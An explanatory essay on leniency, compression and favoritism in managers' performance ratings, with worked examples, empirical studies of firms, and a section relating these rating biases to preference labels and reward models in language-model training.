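# Leniency, centrality and favoritism in subjective performance evaluation, and their counterparts in preference labeling

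## What are leniency, centrality and favoritism, and who is evaluating whom?

In subjective performance evaluation, one person judges another's work and gives a rating that no third party can verify. Typically, a manager grades an employee once a year. Psychologists have studied the errors in such ratings since the early twentieth century, and economists began later. Three distortions recur in their work. Evaluators rate too high on average (leniency), distinguish too little between good and bad work (centrality), and rate some people higher than their work deserves because they like them (favoritism). Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, summarize research in management, psychology, accounting and economics as showing that ratings cluster near the middle of the scale and are often too lenient. Developers of language models now also rely on subjective judgment when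 they ask people, or other models, which of two answers is better and train on the replies.

### One team, five employees

In this example, one supervisor rates a team of five, and we assume for now that anyone could see each person's true performance on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the ratings the supervisor would give under each distortion alone and under all three together.

| Employee | True performance | Leniency | Centrality | Favoritism toward Ben | All three |
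|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 45 | 42 | 30 | 57 |
| Ben | 40 | 55 | 46 | 65 | 86 |
| Carla | 50 | 65 | 50 | 50 | 65 |
| Dev | 60 | 75 | 54 | 60 | 69 |
| Emil | 70 | 85 | 58 | 70 | 73 |
| Average | 50 | 65 | 50 | 55 | 70 |

The lenient supervisor adds 15 points to everyone's rating, which changes neither the order nor the gaps. Under centrality the average stays at 50, but each person's distance from it shrinks to 40% of what it was, so the 40-point gap between Ana and Emil becomes 16. Favoritism gives Ben 25 extra points, enough to pass Carla and Dev. In the last column, Ben ranks first despite being the second-weakest of the five, because his 25 extra points exceed the 16-point range that performance now produces.

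One equation covers all of these cases:

rating = constant + slope × performance + liking + noise

Performance here is the distance from the team's average, so Ana's is −20 and Emil's is +20. The constant is the rating an average performer gets from a supervisor who neither likes nor dislikes them. The slope is how many rating points each point of performance adds. Liking is a bonus or penalty for a particular employee, and noise is anything accidental, such as the supervisor happening to walk in on a bad day. An accurate supervisor of this team has a constant of 50, a slope of 1 and no liking term. Leniency raises the constant (to 65 in the table), and its opposite, severity, lowers it. Centrality lowers the slope (to 0.4), and favoritism adds the liking term. Ben's rating of 86 is 65 + 0.4 × (−10) + 25.

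The equation is a simplification, but it is close to what economists use. In Prendergast and Topel's model in *Favoritism in Organizations* (1996), the supervisor's report is a compressed version of the observed performance, plus a constant, plus a term that grows with the supervisor's liking for the worker. In Golman and Bhatia's *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression* (2012), the expected rating also rises in a straight line with competence, with a slope below 1 and a positive constant. Their model assumes that the evaluator prefers to be accurate.

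Centrality is defined by the slope rather than the spread of ratings because noise also spreads ratings, so widely scattered ratings can still follow performance poorly. Kusterer and Sliwka (2023) measure compression by the slope for this reason. In *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*, they ran an online experiment in which people rated how well strangers transcribed hard-to-read text. In the condition where nobody's pay depended on the rating or its accuracy, the ratings had a variance of 638, against 243 for true performance, and each rater had seen only one of the worker's ten pages.

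### The psychologists' vocabulary

*Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) traces the term "lenient" to a 1929 article by Kneeland and "severe" to a 1931 article by Ford. It also found that researchers used the words loosely. Some defined leniency as a rating higher than the person's behavior warrants. Others defined it as an average rating above the midpoint of the scale, which was by far the most popular way to measure it. This second definition assumes that the average employee performs at the midpoint, but Saal and colleagues point out that employers select and train people to do better than that. The constant in the equation avoids this problem only because the example supplies true performance, which real firms seldom know.

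Centrality has a similar ambiguity. Saal and colleagues recommend using "central tendency" only for ratings that cluster around the midpoint of the scale because the rater is reluctant to use either end, and "restriction of range" for ratings that cluster anywhere. A supervisor who gives everybody between 85 and 90 shows restriction of range but no central tendency. Economists mostly drop the distinction. Golman and Bhatia, for example, call it centrality bias whenever employees' ratings vary too little. The wider meaning fits the equation, since a low slope harms promotion decisions equally wherever on the scale the ratings cluster.

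The halo effect is a different error, though textbooks list it alongside the others. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920 as a tendency to think of a person as generally good or generally inferior, which makes marks for supposedly separate qualities agree too closely. If the supervisor marks each employee separately for accuracy, speed and manner with clients, halo occurs when Emil's accuracy raises the mark for manner. Halo blurs the differences between one person's qualities, while centrality blurs the differences between people on one quality. The supervisor doesn't have to like Emil for halo to occur, though affection may well start it. Saal and colleagues repeat a distinction from the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson between a weak version, in which the general impression only fills in where the evaluator lacks information, and a strong version, in which it changes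 the specific judgment even when the evaluator has all the information needed. Only an experiment can establish the strong version, because accurate employees may really be better with clients.

### Owner, supervisor, subordinate

Economists describe three parties: an owner, who wants to know how well people work in order to pay them and put them in the right jobs; a supervisor, who works for the owner and sees the work; and a subordinate, who does it. Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange (2017) use this setup in *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems*. In their model, neither the firm nor the supervisor sees how hard the subordinate tries. The supervisor sees output and reports on it, and the firm pays according to the report.

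In Prendergast and Topel's model, the supervisor's well-being is the supervisor's own pay plus the subordinate's pay multiplied by how much the supervisor likes the subordinate, which can be a negative number. It does not depend on the firm's profit. A supervisor who likes Ben therefore gains from every dollar that a high rating brings him, while the owner pays that dollar and also bears the loss if Ben gets a job that Dev would have done better. Prendergast and Topel observe that misreporting would have no limit without some penalty for it. So the firm in their model makes its own rough observation of the worker and reduces the supervisor's pay by an amount that grows with the square of the gap between that observation and the supervisor's report.

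A supervisor who owned the team's output would bear the cost directly, but Golman and Bhatia note that managers usually don't own it. Ownership would not fully solve the problem either, because a supervisor who keeps the profits has a reason to go back on promised wages, as Prendergast and Topel point out, and understating good work is one way to do that.

The standard objection to paying only for what can be counted, rather than relying on judgment, is that people neglect the parts of the job that the counts miss. Prendergast and Topel give the usual example of a worker who responds to a higher piece rate by producing more units of lower quality. An evaluator can consider quality, along with work whose results will not show for years. Some indirect evidence that evaluators do this comes from a 2000 study by Hayes and Schaefer, cited by Golman and Bhatia. It found that discretionary pay predicted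 a firm's later performance, as one would expect if those setting the pay had noticed good work before it showed up in the accounts. Golman and Bhatia also cite a book reporting that more than 70% of firms had a formal appraisal system by the early 1990s.

### Error and informativeness

The harm a distorted rating does depends on what its reader knows. Kusterer and Sliwka distinguish rating error from informativeness. Rating error is the average squared gap between the rating and true performance, and it matters to someone who takes ratings at face value. Informativeness is how well a reader who knows the usual biases can work out true performance from the rating. They measure it by the share of the variation in performance that ratings can predict.

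The two measures rank the supervisor's faults differently. In the table, leniency alone produces the largest error (225), followed by favoritism (125) and centrality (72). But an owner who knows that this supervisor always adds 15 points can subtract them, and one who knows that the slope is 0.4 can stretch the compressed ratings back out, so the ratings in both of those columns predict 100% of the variation in performance. The ratings in the favoritism column predict only 56%, because the owner does not know whom the supervisor likes. With all three distortions together, the figure falls to about 5%. Centrality alone does not reduce predictive power in this noiseless example, but when combined with favoritism it shrinks the part of the rating that reflects work and leaves Ben's gift at full size.

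The subtraction works only when the owner knows the constant. Suppose Farah, on another team, has a true score of 75 and an accurate supervisor, who gives her a 75. Emil's true score is 70, but his lenient supervisor gives him an 85. The owner will promote Farah if they know about the extra 15 points, and Emil if they don't. The same distinction appears in Kusterer and Sliwka's model, where the average strength of supervisors' concern for workers and its variation between supervisors both add to rating error, but only the variation makes ratings less informative. According to Frederiksen and colleagues, a firm that knows which supervisors are lenient writes contracts that cancel the leniency, but if the firm doesn't know, the subordinates of lenient supervisors earn more for the same work. Favoritism works the same way in Prendergast and Topel's model, where a predictable average preference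 for some group has no effect on pay or incentives, but uncertainty about a supervisor's preferences does.

Prendergast and Topel note in a footnote that the correction needs a continuous scale. If supervisors can report only "good" or "bad", a general shift in how much they like their employees changes how often each word appears, and performance becomes much harder to recover from the ratings. If the team's compressed ratings are rounded to the nearest ten, Ben, Carla and Dev all receive 50, and stretching the scale afterward cannot separate them. Leniency causes a similar problem at the top of a scale. A supervisor who adds 40 points but cannot go above 100 gives Dev and Emil the same mark.

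One way an owner can learn the constant is to have several evaluators rate the same people. *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects* describes a standard tool for this, the facets model, which gives each rater a severity number and subtracts it from the logarithm of the odds of a higher score. According to the same paper, one fixed number per rater is often too strict an assumption, because a rater's severity is likely to fluctuate.

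Dexter, Vasilopoulos and Fahy (2025), in *Adjusting for Resident Rater Leniency or Severity Improves the Reliability*, tried a related correction at the University of Florida, where 85 resident physicians had filled in 3,302 evaluations of 108 anesthesiologists over a year. Differences between the residents accounted for 40% of the variation in scores, and differences between the doctors they rated accounted for 22%. On the raw scores, none of the doctors differed reliably from the average of 4.63 out of 5. After Dexter and colleagues adjusted for each resident's leniency, 7 doctors were reliably below average and 17 above. They also changed the score to whether a resident had given top marks on every item, so the leniency correction may not explain all of the improvement. The correction needs raters who have scored some of the same people, so it can't be used in a team with a single supervisor.

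### The same relation in preference training

Preference training involves similar roles. The developer of a language model takes the owner's role, and a labeler, who may be a contractor, a user or another language model, takes the supervisor's. The model being trained, which researchers call the policy, produces the work. Labelers usually compare two answers to a prompt, A and B, rather than grade a single answer. They produce a preference label, which is a record of which answer is better and sometimes by how much.

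The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a numerical score. The link between scores and labels is a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)))

P is the probability that a labeler picks A, r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub> are the two scores, and exp(z) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a 1-point lead for A gives 73%, and a 3-point lead gives 95%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. If labelers choose A over B 73 times in 100, fitting moves the scores to about 1 point apart. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. This hints that the distortions of a grade need not carry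 over unchanged to a comparison.

In the last step the developer trains the policy to produce answers with high scores, but charges it for drifting away from its starting point. The quantity to maximize is the average score minus β times the drift. The drift is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of (new probability ÷ base probability), where the base probability is the chance that the model would have given that answer before this training. The number β sets the price of drifting. At the best balance, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another can bring no gain, so the score minus β times that logarithm must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives the optimal policy:

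new probability of an answer ∝ base probability × exp(r/β)

Here r is the answer's score, and ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing by the total over all possible answers makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a model starts with a 90% chance of giving an answer that scores 0 and a 10% chance of giving one that scores 2, theSecond answer's probability rises only to 14% with β at 5, but to 45% with β at 1 and 86% with β at 0.5. The formula has no separate term for merit, so 2 points that come from a labeler's bias raise an answer's probability exactly as much as 2 points that it earned.

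## How common are inflated and compressed ratings, and how can they be told from good work?

Supervisors in large firms seldom use the bottom of the rating scale. Rilke and Sliwka brought together published distributions from firms with five-point scales, using a survey of 63 of the Fortune 100 companies, five studies that Frederiksen, Lange and Kriechel had compared in 2017, and data from a multinational with 3,822 managers in Germany and 2,540 in the United States. Supervisors hardly ever gave either of the two lowest grades. The most common grade was the middle one or the one above it, and far more employees were near the top of the scale than near the bottom. Rilke and Sliwka also cite other studies that document such patterns, including one by Frank Moers from 2005.

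The National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991), a review of evidence for US federal policy makers, reports that 93% to 99% of private organizations appraised their salaried staff. Most of them described their ratings as skewed, with most employees rated "fully satisfactory or above". The council warns that its informants were mainly personnel managers, who have some interest in making their systems look good. If that affected their answers, they probably understated the skew. In one of the surveys, only 20 to 25% of organizations made supervisors rank employees or fit their ratings to a bell curve.

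Frederiksen and colleagues give exact figures for one employer, a Scandinavian service firm, based on 85,269 yearly ratings:

| Rating | 1 (unsatisfactory) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (outstanding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings | 0.1% | 3.1% | 50.8% | 40.2% | 5.9% |

Bunching is more striking here than inflation. The average rating is about 3.5, only half a grade above the midpoint, but 91% of the ratings fall in two grades. This happened although the firm encouraged supervisors to use the whole scale and held occasional training meetings to help them calibrate.

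A Harvard Business School teaching case (1990) describes a similar problem at the drug company Merck, where managers tended to give everyone much the same rating regardless of performance. Employees told interviewers that outstanding performers often received only slightly larger raises than average performers, and that in many cases nobody had clearly identified the outstanding performers. These complaints are about bunched ratings, and would apply equally to a firm whose average rating was low.

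Adding grades to a scale is unlikely to stop ratings from bunching. The National Academies reviewed the research on rating formats and concluded that the type of scale matters relatively little if the qualities to be rated are well chosen and the grades clearly defined. Reliability drops with fewer than three grades or more than nine, and going above five brings little benefit.

### Why a skewed distribution proves little

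Employers select their staff, as Saal and colleagues noted, and selection can leave the bottom of the scale empty. Suppose a firm hires the better half of its applicants and defines its five grades by fifths of the whole applicant pool. An accurate supervisor would give 40% of the staff the top grade, 40% the second and 20% the middle one, leaving the lowest two unused. Selection also narrows the spread of performance. If performance among the applicants follows a bell curve, the standard deviation among those hired is 40% smaller than in the whole pool. Good hiring can therefore make ratings look both lenient and compressed even when supervisors make no errors.

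A 3% share of low ratings might be about right at the Scandinavian firm. Frederiksen and colleagues describe it as an attractive employer with a highly educated workforce, and its employees earn 85% more than the national average.

How clearly bias can be identified also depends on how the scale defines its grades. Rilke and Sliwka point out that bias is impossible to identify clearly on a scale from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding", because "outstanding" has no objective definition. Some firms instead define each grade by rank, so that a 5 means the best 20% of the current staff. If supervisors using such a scale give 40% of the staff a 5, at least half of those ratings are wrong, however talented the workforce is.

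### Separating bias from quality

Experiments give the clearest answer because the researcher knows how well each person worked. Rilke and Sliwka, who reused the data from Kusterer and Sliwka's transcription experiment, report that raters were substantially lenient when they knew their rating would determine the worker's bonus. The raters' errors were also much larger than their limited information could explain. Selection cannot account for either result. But these raters were strangers judging a short online task, and a manager who will see Ana every day for years may feel more pressure to be lenient.

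Researchers inside a firm can compare ratings with an objective measure such as sales or investment returns. If one supervisor's team gets higher ratings than other teams but no better results, leniency is a likely explanation. But such measures miss parts of the job. If an employee's rating is higher than their sales suggest, the supervisor may be biased, or may have noticed that the employee spends hours training new colleagues.

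A third approach is to follow the same employee from one supervisor to another. The employee's talent changes little with the move, so a jump in the rating must come from something else. This method can show differences between supervisors but not a bias they all share. If every supervisor in the firm adds 15 points, moving doesn't change anyone's rating. A jump also doesn't prove leniency, since people may work better for one supervisor than for another. Researchers need data on both moves between supervisors and objective results in the same firm to distinguish leniency from better work.

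### Generous raters at a Scandinavian firm

Frederiksen and colleagues had both kinds of data. Their firm employed about 13,000 people at any one time, roughly half of them in several hundred branches and the rest in a central office. The records run from 2004 to 2014 and cover 14,214 rated employees and 2,730 supervisors. Because so few ratings fell outside the two middle grades, the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as a pass and anything lower as a fail. About 46% of ratings were passes. They then estimated this equation:

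pass = worker effect + supervisor effect + adjustments + noise

The adjustments cover factors such as age, job level and year. The worker effect is the part of a rating that follows an employee from one supervisor to the next, and the supervisor effect is the part shared by the employees a supervisor manages over time. Suppose Carla passes in 50% of her years under one supervisor and 70% of her years under another, and others who move between the two show the same gap. The equation attributes those 20 percentage points to the difference between the supervisors. The method needs many such moves, which this firm had. The average employee had 3.3 supervisors over the period, and the average supervisor managed 27 people.

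It also requires that employees not move because their work is already improving or declining. To check this, Frederiksen and colleagues sorted supervisors by how often they passed employees other than the mover. Employees about to leave a high rater for a low rater had been passing as often as those about to join another high rater. Their pass rate dropped only after the move, and the pass rate of employees who moved from a low rater to a high rater rose by a similar amount.

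Supervisors differed a great deal in how generously they rated. With only a few years of ratings per supervisor, luck makes some look more generous or stricter than they are, and correcting for this reduced the variance of the supervisor effect by about a third. After the correction, a supervisor one standard deviation more generous than average raised an employee's chance of passing by 13.7 percentage points. Moving from a supervisor at the 10th percentile of generosity to one at the 90th raised it by 35 points. Ratings varied even more with the employee than with the supervisor, with a standard deviation of 25.9 points between employees.

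### Leniency or good management?

Leniency and good management can leave identical marks on the ratings. In the model that Frederiksen and colleagues use, a supervisor gets some satisfaction from each point of overstatement but dislikes inaccuracy, and the dislike grows with the square of the overstatement. If x is the number of points added, the supervisor chooses x to maximize

g × x − (k/2) × x²

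where g measures the taste for generosity and k the taste for accuracy. The best choice is x = g/k. A supervisor with g at 6 and k at 0.4 adds 15 points to everyone's rating.

In the model, a good manager makes effort easier for employees. An employee's disutility from effort is effort² ÷ (2m), where m is the supervisor's managerial ability. If each rating point brings the employee b in pay, the employee's best level of effort is b × m. With b at 0.5, replacing a manager whose m is 20 with one whose m is 50 raises effort, and therefore output, from 10 to 25. An accurate rating rises by 15 points, the same amount that the lenient supervisor added without any change in output. The supervisor effect in the data is the sum of leniency and the effect of managerial ability.

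Outcomes other than ratings can help distinguish lenient supervisors from good managers. In the model, better management raises output, while leniency leaves it unchanged. The effect on pay depends on whether the firm knows how lenient and how able its supervisors are. A firm that knows this subtracts the leniency when it sets pay and rewards good managers. The table lists which outcomes should rise with the supervisor effect in each case, and which did rise at the firm.

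| Outcome | Leniency, firm knows | Leniency, firm doesn't know | Good management, firm knows | Good management, firm doesn't know | At the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| How closely pay follows ratings | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Team's output | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supervisor's own pay | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Employees' benefit from the match | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, modestly |

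The most important finding is that output tended to be higher under more generous supervisors. From 2007 to 2010 the firm ranked its branches within groups of about 17 similar ones, using financial results, customer satisfaction and other indicators. A branch whose supervisor was one standard deviation more generous ranked a little under one place higher. It was also 6.4 percentage points more likely to finish in the top half, against an average of 48%, though this second estimate is statistically weak. Among about 2,500 employees who managed clients' portfolios in 2014 and 2015, portfolio growth was about 1 percentage point higher under a supervisor one standard deviation more generous. The average portfolio shrank by 7.4% in that period.

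The firm seemed to value its high raters too. They earned about 2% more for each standard deviation of generosity, and their own bosses were 6 percentage points more likely to give them a pass. Their employees were somewhat more likely to stay with the firm and slightly more satisfied with their supervisor in surveys whose individual answers the firm never saw. In the model, a fully informed firm would set pay so that employees gained nothing from having a particular supervisor. Frederiksen and colleagues therefore conclude that the firm knew much but not everything about its supervisors. Consistent with this, the pay advantage of working for a high rater was smaller when the supervisor had rated people for longer.

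These findings rule out leniency as the only reason for the differences between supervisors, but it may have played a part. Frederiksen and colleagues acknowledge that leniency might raise output, for instance by creating goodwill or by putting a bonus within reach of people who would otherwise have given up on it. The branch results also cover too few years to follow the same branch through a change of supervisor. A good location could therefore explain both a branch's strong results and its high ratings, although ranking it against similar branches reduces that risk.

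Even so, a generous rater isn't necessarily biased, which limits the use of leniency corrections like Dexter and colleagues'. The residents in that study did not manage the anesthesiologists they rated, but a supervisor helps produce the work being rated. If a team earns more 4s and 5s because its supervisor runs it well, subtracting the difference takes away credit its members earned. Frederiksen and colleagues warn against forced rating curves for the same reason.

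### What one year under a high rater is worth

A high rater's effect on pay outlasts the year of the rating. Employees earned about 3.3% more under a supervisor whose ratings were at the 90th percentile than under one at the 10th. Part of that gap may reflect which employees work for which supervisors, because it shrank to 0.9% when Frederiksen and colleagues looked only at changes in the same employee's pay. But raises tend to persist, and high raters' employees were also promoted more often.

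To estimate the total, the researchers calculated how one year under a supervisor one standard deviation more generous affects earnings over the next 20 years, discounted at 5% a year. That year raised the chance of promotion by about half a percentage point, and a promotion raised pay by 16% on average. Over 20 years, this adds up to about 1% of one year's salary. The direct effect on pay adds 1.2% if it disappears after four years and 3.8% if it never does, for a total of 2.2 to 4.7%. Supervisors at the 10th and 90th percentiles of generosity are about two and a half standard deviations apart, so the difference between them comes to the 6 to 12% of a year's salary that the researchers report.

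Whether that is unfair depends on why the ratings were high. If a better manager made the employee more productive, the firm is paying for real output. But the employee was still lucky to get that manager, and an equally talented colleague may have lost most of a month's pay by being assigned to someone else.

### Supervisors who tell their employees apart

High or low average ratings concern the constant in the rating equation. In *Supervisor Accuracy in Subjective Evaluations and Employee Careers*, Kanayama, Kawata and Kitagawa (2025) studied something closer to the slope, which is how far supervisors distinguish between good and bad work. They used records from 2006 to 2019 on male employees below management level at a large Japanese manufacturer, where supervisors rated on a seven-point scale. They reasoned that a supervisor who can't see someone's work clearly will rely on what is typical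 and give ratings near the average, while one who can will spread them out. They therefore treated widely spread ratings as a sign of accuracy, after removing the usual rating level for each employee, supervisor, division and year.

Employees were promoted more often under supervisors who spread their ratings more widely. Having a supervisor at the 90th percentile of spread rather than the 10th was associated with a 7.2-percentage-point higher chance of promotion in a given year, when the average chance was 13%. Kanayama and colleagues also followed employees through their first change of supervisor. Those who moved to a supervisor with above-median spread were 10.0 percentage points more likely to be promoted in the third year after the move, with no clear effect before then. The company assigned people centrally, which makes it less likely that ambitious employees had sought out these supervisors.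 In two of the three robustness checks, the estimates stayed similar but lost statistical significance.

These promotion results don't show that the supervisors were accurate. Suppose the firm promotes anyone rated 70 or more and the average rating is 50. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 2% of employees qualify when the standard deviation is 10, and about 16% when it is 20, even if the supervisor assigned the ratings at random. Kanayama and colleagues also found that high-spread supervisors gave higher ratings at the top of the distribution and lower ones at the bottom, but random ratings with a wide spread would show the same pattern.

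A better test is how people fare after promotion, because someone promoted by chance should do no better than usual under the next supervisor. Employees promoted under high-spread supervisors later received about 0.05 more promotions per person, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Kanayama and colleagues also found that supervisors who had joined the company more recently spread their ratings more. So did those who reported frequent or heavy drinking, perhaps because sociable supervisors learn more about their staff. Employees who drank gained no detectable extra advantage from a supervisor who also drank, which is some evidence against simple favoritism. Supervisors who rated generously on average spread their ratings less, plausibly because they ran out of room at the top of the scale. The study can't establish whether supervisors who spread their ratings more were more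 accurate, because the manufacturer's records covered ratings, pay grades, staff surveys and health checks, but not individual output like the portfolio returns at the Scandinavian firm.

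## Why would an evaluator who wants to be accurate inflate and compress ratings?

A supervisor who sees only part of someone's work has good reason to rate close to the average. Kanayama and colleagues assumed that supervisors at the Japanese manufacturer did so for this reason. The same lack of information can also raise ratings. Golman and Bhatia derive both effects for a manager who doesn't want to flatter anyone and would give every employee exactly the right rating if their true performance were visible.

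### The best estimate

Golman and Bhatia call their manager Alice. She knows that employees' competence follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation, θ, of 8. She sees only their performance, which is competence plus luck, and luck averages zero with a standard deviation, σ, of 6.

Barry performs like someone with a competence of 60. Alice shouldn't take this at face value, because people who do well have usually had some luck. Performance varies among employees partly because competence does (a variance of 8², or 64) and partly because luck does (6², or 36). Competence therefore accounts for 64% of the variation, and Alice should credit Barry with 64% of his 10-point lead over the average. Her best estimate of his competence is 56.4. Bob performs like a 40, and her best estimate for him is 43.6. If x̄ is average competence and y is the performance she sees, then

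best estimate = x̄ + (y − x̄) × θ² / (σ² + θ²)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to combine new evidence with prior knowledge, applied to bell curves. It shrinks a 20-point gap in performance to a 12.8-point gap in estimates.

Wanting to be accurate is enough to produce this compression. *Multi-Rater Performance Evaluations and Incentives* (Ockenfels, Sliwka and Werner, 2024) models supervisors who care only about getting the rating right, and their ratings shrink toward the average in the same way. Ratings shrink less when the evaluator has more information. If Alice had three independent observations of Barry, each as noisy as the first and averaging 60, she would credit him with 84% of his lead.

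### The markup

Alice's best estimate may be wrong. After she sees Barry's performance, her belief about his competence is a bell curve centered on 56.4, with a variance of σ²θ²/(σ² + θ²), which is 23.04 here, and a standard deviation of 4.8. Golman and Bhatia assume that she minds each point of underrating λ times as much as each point of overrating, with λ = 6 in this example. This may be because she sympathizes with her employees, or because she doesn't want to discourage them or start an argument.

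Suppose Alice raises Barry's rating slightly above 56.4. Each added point removes 6 units of regret if the rating is too low and adds 1 if it is already too high. At 56.4 the two cases are equally likely, so a higher rating lowers her expected regret. As she raises the rating, it becomes less likely to be too low, and she stops when 6 times the chance that it is too low equals the chance that it is too high. This happens when the chances are 1/7 and 6/7. For any λ, her best rating is the λ/(λ + 1) quantile of her beliefs, meaning the point that she thinks Barry's competence falls below with probability λ/(λ + 1). If λ is 1, this is the median of her beliefs, which is her best estimate, so there is no markup.

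On a bell curve, the 6/7 point lies 1.07 standard deviations above the center, and 1.07 × 4.8 is about 5.1. Barry therefore gets about 61.5 and Bob about 48.7. Barry's rating is higher than the performance Alice saw, even though she thinks that luck probably helped him. The full formula is

rating = x̄ + (y − x̄) × θ² / (σ² + θ²) + √(2σ²θ² / (σ² + θ²)) × erf⁻¹((λ − 1) / (λ + 1))

The square root covers the whole fraction, including the 2, and erf⁻¹ is the inverse error function, which locates points on a bell curve. When λ is 6, the erf⁻¹ term is about 0.755 and the square root is about 6.79. More luck in performance makes Alice less certain, which raises the markup.

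### The weakest employees gain most

Luck evens out over many employees, so the formula also gives the average rating at each level of true competence. Employees with a true competence of 40 get 48.7 on average, which is 8.7 points too high, while those at 60 get 61.5, which is only 1.5 points too high. The error shrinks because compression pulls ratings toward the average, while the markup adds the same 5.1 points to everyone's. Above a competence of about 64, compression takes away more than the markup adds, so on average Alice underrates the best 4% or so of her employees.

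In the rating equation, Alice has a constant of 55.1 and a slope of 0.64. Her ratings have a standard deviation of 6.4, compared with 8 for true competence. 79% of her employees get a rating above 50, the true average. Golman and Bhatia call this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average.

Golman and Bhatia point out that a dislike of underrating can lower the average rating if low competence is common, high competence is rare and performance is noisy enough. Suppose nine employees in ten have a competence of 40, the tenth has 90, and Alice can't tell them apart. If she rates everyone 40, she underrates a tenth of them by 50 points, for an average regret of 30. If she rates everyone 90, she overrates nine-tenths of them by 50 points, for an average regret of 45. Any rating in between also gives an average regret above 30, so she gives everyone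 a 40, although average competence is 45. Golman and Bhatia see no empirical basis for such a distribution. A negative markup is more likely to come from a manager who minds overrating more than underrating, perhaps because they are responsible for the pay that follows from the rating.

### Sympathy against accuracy

The value of λ can come from sympathy. Golman and Bhatia show this with a manager who minds errors in both directions equally but is glad when an employee earns more. Suppose Alice loses 1 unit for every point of error and gains 5/7 of a unit for every rating point, because ratings raise pay. Adding a point to a rating that is too low then gains her 1 + 5/7, and adding a point to one that is already too high loses her 1 − 5/7. The gain is six times the loss, so she behaves exactly as she did with λ at 6. If pay stops depending on ratings, λ falls to 1 and her leniency disappears,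 but the compression remains.

Prendergast and Topel weigh the same two motives, but in their model the penalty grows with the square of the error. In the version that Kusterer and Sliwka use, the supervisor chooses the rating that maximizes

concern × benefit × rating − (weight ÷ 2) × expected squared error

Concern is how much the supervisor values the worker's well-being compared with the supervisor's own. Benefit is how much money and satisfaction the worker gains from one more rating point. Weight is how much the supervisor minds rating errors, whether out of conscience or because the employer pays for accuracy.

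The expected squared error is the variance of the supervisor's beliefs plus the square of the gap between the rating and the best estimate. The variance is the same whatever rating the supervisor gives, so only the gap matters. That leaves the trade-off in Frederiksen and colleagues' model, with the taste for generosity split into concern and benefit, and the best markup is again the taste for generosity divided by the taste for accuracy:

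rating = best estimate + concern × benefit ÷ weight

If the supervisor values a dollar for the worker at 20 cents, a rating point brings the worker $10, and the weight is 0.4, the markup is 5 points.

In Prendergast and Topel's original version, supervisors' concern for their workers averages zero, so they mark some workers up and others down without being lenient on average. Kusterer and Sliwka assume a positive average because experiments show that most people care somewhat about others.

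The original version gives another reason for compression. The employer checks the report against its own observation, so the supervisor tries to guess what the employer saw. If all workers were equally talented and tried equally hard, an unusual performance could only be luck and wouldn't help the supervisor guess. The safest report would be the performance everyone expected. Prendergast and Topel note that any evaluator whose reports are checked against someone else's observation has this incentive, even without favorites.

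### When sympathy varies between supervisors

With Alice's numbers, ratings predict 64% of the variation in competence. That figure stays the same if every supervisor adds the same known markup of 5 points. Now suppose concern varies between supervisors, so that the markup still averages 5 points but has a standard deviation of 5. The ratings then predict only 40% of the variation, because an employer who sees a 60 can't tell whether it came from a strict supervisor whose best estimate was 60 or a generous one whose best estimate was 50.

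Compression makes this loss worse, as it did with the favoritism toward Ben, because it shrinks differences in competence but not in generosity. If the same supervisors reported performance as they saw it and then added the same markups, their ratings would predict 51%.

An employer may be able to motivate workers despite this. Giebe and Gürtler (2008), in *Optimal Contracts for Lenient Supervisors*, consider a firm that doesn't know how much its supervisors care about the worker, and asks them only whether the worker made the required effort. Under the best contract, supervisors earn a flat wage. Those who don't care about the worker tell the truth, and the rest always give a good report. The firm makes up for their leniency through the worker's pay. If the effort costs the worker $10 and one supervisor in four is truthful, the firm pays a $40 bonus for a good report and a base wage of −$30.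 A worker who makes the effort ends up with zero. A worker who shirks also averages zero, because three supervisors in four would award the bonus anyway, so shirking offers no advantage. But the worker must be able to afford a negative base wage, and the reports would be little help in deciding whom to promote.

### What better information changes

Better information reduces compression in both models, but it reduces leniency only in Golman and Bhatia's. In the table, the standard deviation of competence stays at 8 while the amount of luck varies. Alice's λ is 6, and the supervisor with the squared penalty has a markup of 5.

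| Standard deviation of luck | Slope in both models | Alice's markup | Markup with a squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 3.0 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 5.1 | 5 |
| 12 | 0.31 | 7.1 | 5 |

Alice's regret grows in proportion to her error. When she knows the truth, the first point of overrating therefore bothers her as much as any later one, and her sympathy is too weak to outweigh it, so she adds nothing. With a squared penalty, the first small step above the truth carries almost no penalty, so a sympathetic supervisor inflates ratings even with perfect information. Kusterer and Sliwka attribute the different predictions mainly to Alice's stronger dislike of underrating. But when regret is proportional to the error, ordinary sympathy is enough to make underrating feel worse than overrating, so the shape of the penalty matters too.

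The models therefore imply different remedies. Golman and Bhatia recommend clearer criteria, which would make performance easier to judge and so reduce both distortions. If supervisors behave as in the squared-penalty model, clearer criteria would not change leniency. To reduce it, the employer would have to reward accuracy or make pay depend less on ratings.

Evidence on whether uncertainty causes leniency is mixed. Golman and Bhatia cite a 2011 field study by Bol, which found more bias where information was hard to gather and managers had strong relationships with employees. They also cite research showing that financial analysts are more lenient when earnings are harder to forecast, though they doubt that fairness is the analysts' main motive. But hard-to-observe jobs and hard-to-forecast companies may also differ from others in many other ways. Kusterer and Sliwka ran an experiment that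 varied only the information, showing some raters four pages of a worker's output instead of one. Average ratings fell by only about 1 point with the extra pages, which was not statistically significant.

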